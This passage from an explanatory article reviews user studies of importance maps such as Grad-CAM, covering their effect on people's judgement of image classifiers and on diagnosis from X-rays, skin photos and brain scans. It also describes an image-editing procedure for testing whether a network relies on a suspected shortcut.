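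In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and had to choose the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the ratings in HIVE are too fine-grained and that the study presents the matching networks differently from how they work. These concerns are reasonable but apply mainly to the matching networks, not to Grad-CAM.

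Confirmation bias probably explains part of the first result. If a network calls a husky a wolf and the map marks the animal's face, the map looks sensible, because a wolf's face would also be good evidence for "wolf". People who see only the map for the predicted class can't compare it with the map for "husky", which might mark the same face.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject ResNet-34's labels. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. In the test set, a third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial images, which the network also got wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

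| Shown as well | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Highlighted main object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The fourth row comes from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph and ignores the classifier. On ImageNet, neither importance map was significantly better than this program. Similar training images helped more than Grad-CAM, and 11 experts also found them more useful. On the harder task of recognising dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation and with the similar images. About 67% of the test images had wrong labels, so someone who rejected every label would have been right more often than any of the groups were on dogs.

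The researchers also estimated the results for ordinary photographs, where most labels are right. For ImageNet, accepting every label above a fixed confidence gave 80.8% accuracy. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. The program that ignores the classifier produced gains in the same range, so the heatmaps may have helped by showing people which object to look at rather than how the network made its decision. On dog breeds, people did worse than the fixed rule, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

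Nguyen and colleagues also found that common localisation scores, including the pointing game, correlated poorly with how well people did, so the method that scores best on them won't necessarily help its users.

Another way to test whether people understand a network is to ask them to predict its answers. In Colin, Fel and colleagues' *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 participants first studied examples of a network's predictions, with or without importance maps. They then predicted its answers for new images without maps, so a map could help only if it had taught them something general about the network. Maps helped in two of three scenarios: recognising a biased classifier and learning how a network distinguishes leaves that untrained people can't tell apart. They didn't help people to understand a network's mistakes on ImageNet. There, knowing which region influenced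 the network may not be enough, because two similar classes can depend on different features of the same region.

### Maps in medical diagnosis

Doctors may see importance maps while deciding on a diagnosis, so the quality of the maps and their effect on the doctor both matter. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods of making maps for chest X-rays by comparing the maps to radiologists' outlines of disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best at locating disease, but all seven methods were significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap was largest for small areas and complicated shapes.

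When a map misses the disease, that alone doesn't show whether the error comes from the map or the network. Either way, a map that often misses the disease is a poor guide for a radiologist trying to locate it. The maps matched the location of the disease better when the network was more confident, so they were least helpful in the doubtful cases.

In the largest recent study of how such maps affect decisions, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 images with and without help from a network, which classified 10 of them correctly. Everyone saw the network's prediction and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation.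 The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | When the network was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Adding Grad-CAM maps to the network's prediction made very little difference. Text helped people more when the network was right and hurt them more when it was wrong, which suggests that they followed the network more closely without getting better at spotting its errors. Help was useful overall because the network was usually right. With Grad-CAM, the gains and losses would cancel out if the network were right about 62% of the time, assuming people still followed it as much.

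Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The network's predictions raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average. Grad-CAM made the physicians more confident. Their accuracy rose most when they saw the prediction alone, although the differences between explanations were not significant.

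The network's wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the physicians' expertise. That may be part of the reason, since medical students relied on the network more in the same task. But wrong advice can lower accuracy only by changing right answers to wrong ones, and the physicians got few answers right without the advice. So the result is weak evidence that doctors resist bad advice in cases they would normally get right.

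The researchers recommend that users commit to a diagnosis before they see the network's answer. They explain in Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that seeing the answer first makes people more likely to defer to it. The evidence in the preprint is mixed. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Among the public, the share of people who were right only when the network was right was an average of 8.4 points higher when they saw its answer first, but this difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for other differences. Still, committing to a diagnosis first takes little effort and leaves a record of what the doctor thought independently.

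People can also rely too little on AI advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 brain CT scans. They saw every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. The annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding.

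*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published a trial with the same design and number of participants. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. A doctor who would be right in 80% of such cases without AI (odds of 4 to 1) would then be right in about 88% (7.4 to 1). The 1.84-fold increase in odds combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and it leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. These reports also don't describe the annotations as importance maps. The annotations may only have marked the bleeding, without showing what drove the classification.

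The results of the skin and brain studies conflict less than they appear to. The AI was right on 80% of the brain scans, so people had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Anything that makes people follow such a system more closely will usually improve their average accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise its mistakes. With a less accurate system, the same effect would make their decisions worse.

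*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations combining text with marked regions significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses. But trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works, because more trust helps only if it rises mainly when the system is right.

### Checking a suspicion by editing the image

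Maps are most useful as a source of suspicions that the user then tests. A map that marks a tag may be a false alarm, and Lapuschkin and colleagues settled the question by removing the tag from one picture and adding it to another. A careful check along these lines has five steps:

1. Compute maps with at least two methods that work differently, such as HiResCAM and occlusion, for the predicted class and its closest rival.
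2. Choose a region that looks suspicious in any of the maps.
3. Remove it, run the network again and record the change in the class score.
4. Do the same with an unmarked region of the same size.
5. Add the suspicious region to images of other classes.

Comparing maps from different methods shows whether a marked region depends on the choice of method. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that the network relies on the region, because several methods tend to mark strong edges. Comparing maps for different classes shows whether the region favours one class over another. If the maps for "wolf" and "husky" mark the snow equally, either the snow matters for both classes or the method isn't sensitive to the class, and editing the image can show which.

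Suppose a network gives the following scores for "horse":

| Image | "Horse" score |
|---|---|
| Horse with a tag | 6.0 |
| The same, with the tag removed | 2.0 |
| The same, with a patch of grass removed instead | 5.7 |
| Car | −3.0 |
| Car with the tag added | 3.5 |

Removing the tag lowers the score by 4.0, while removing the grass lowers it by only 0.3, so the disturbance from editing is unlikely to explain the larger drop. If removing the tag had lowered the score by only 0.4, the map would probably have overstated the tag's importance.

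Adding the tag to the car can reveal a reliance on the tag that removing it from the horse image would miss. If the horse alone is enough for a high score, removing the tag may change little, even if the network would classify almost anything with a tag as a horse. The test should record the score as well as the label, because the score can fall a long way before the label changes. It should also cover many images and use more than one way of filling the gap left by the tag, since a single edit may have an unusual effect.

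Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this kind in 2022 to confirm which of their networks relied on a planted shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the network had not assigned to the shortcut's class, and measured how often the network switched to that class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10%. The test also works for a blurred background, which the maps didn't reliably reveal, but only if someone thinks to test for blur.
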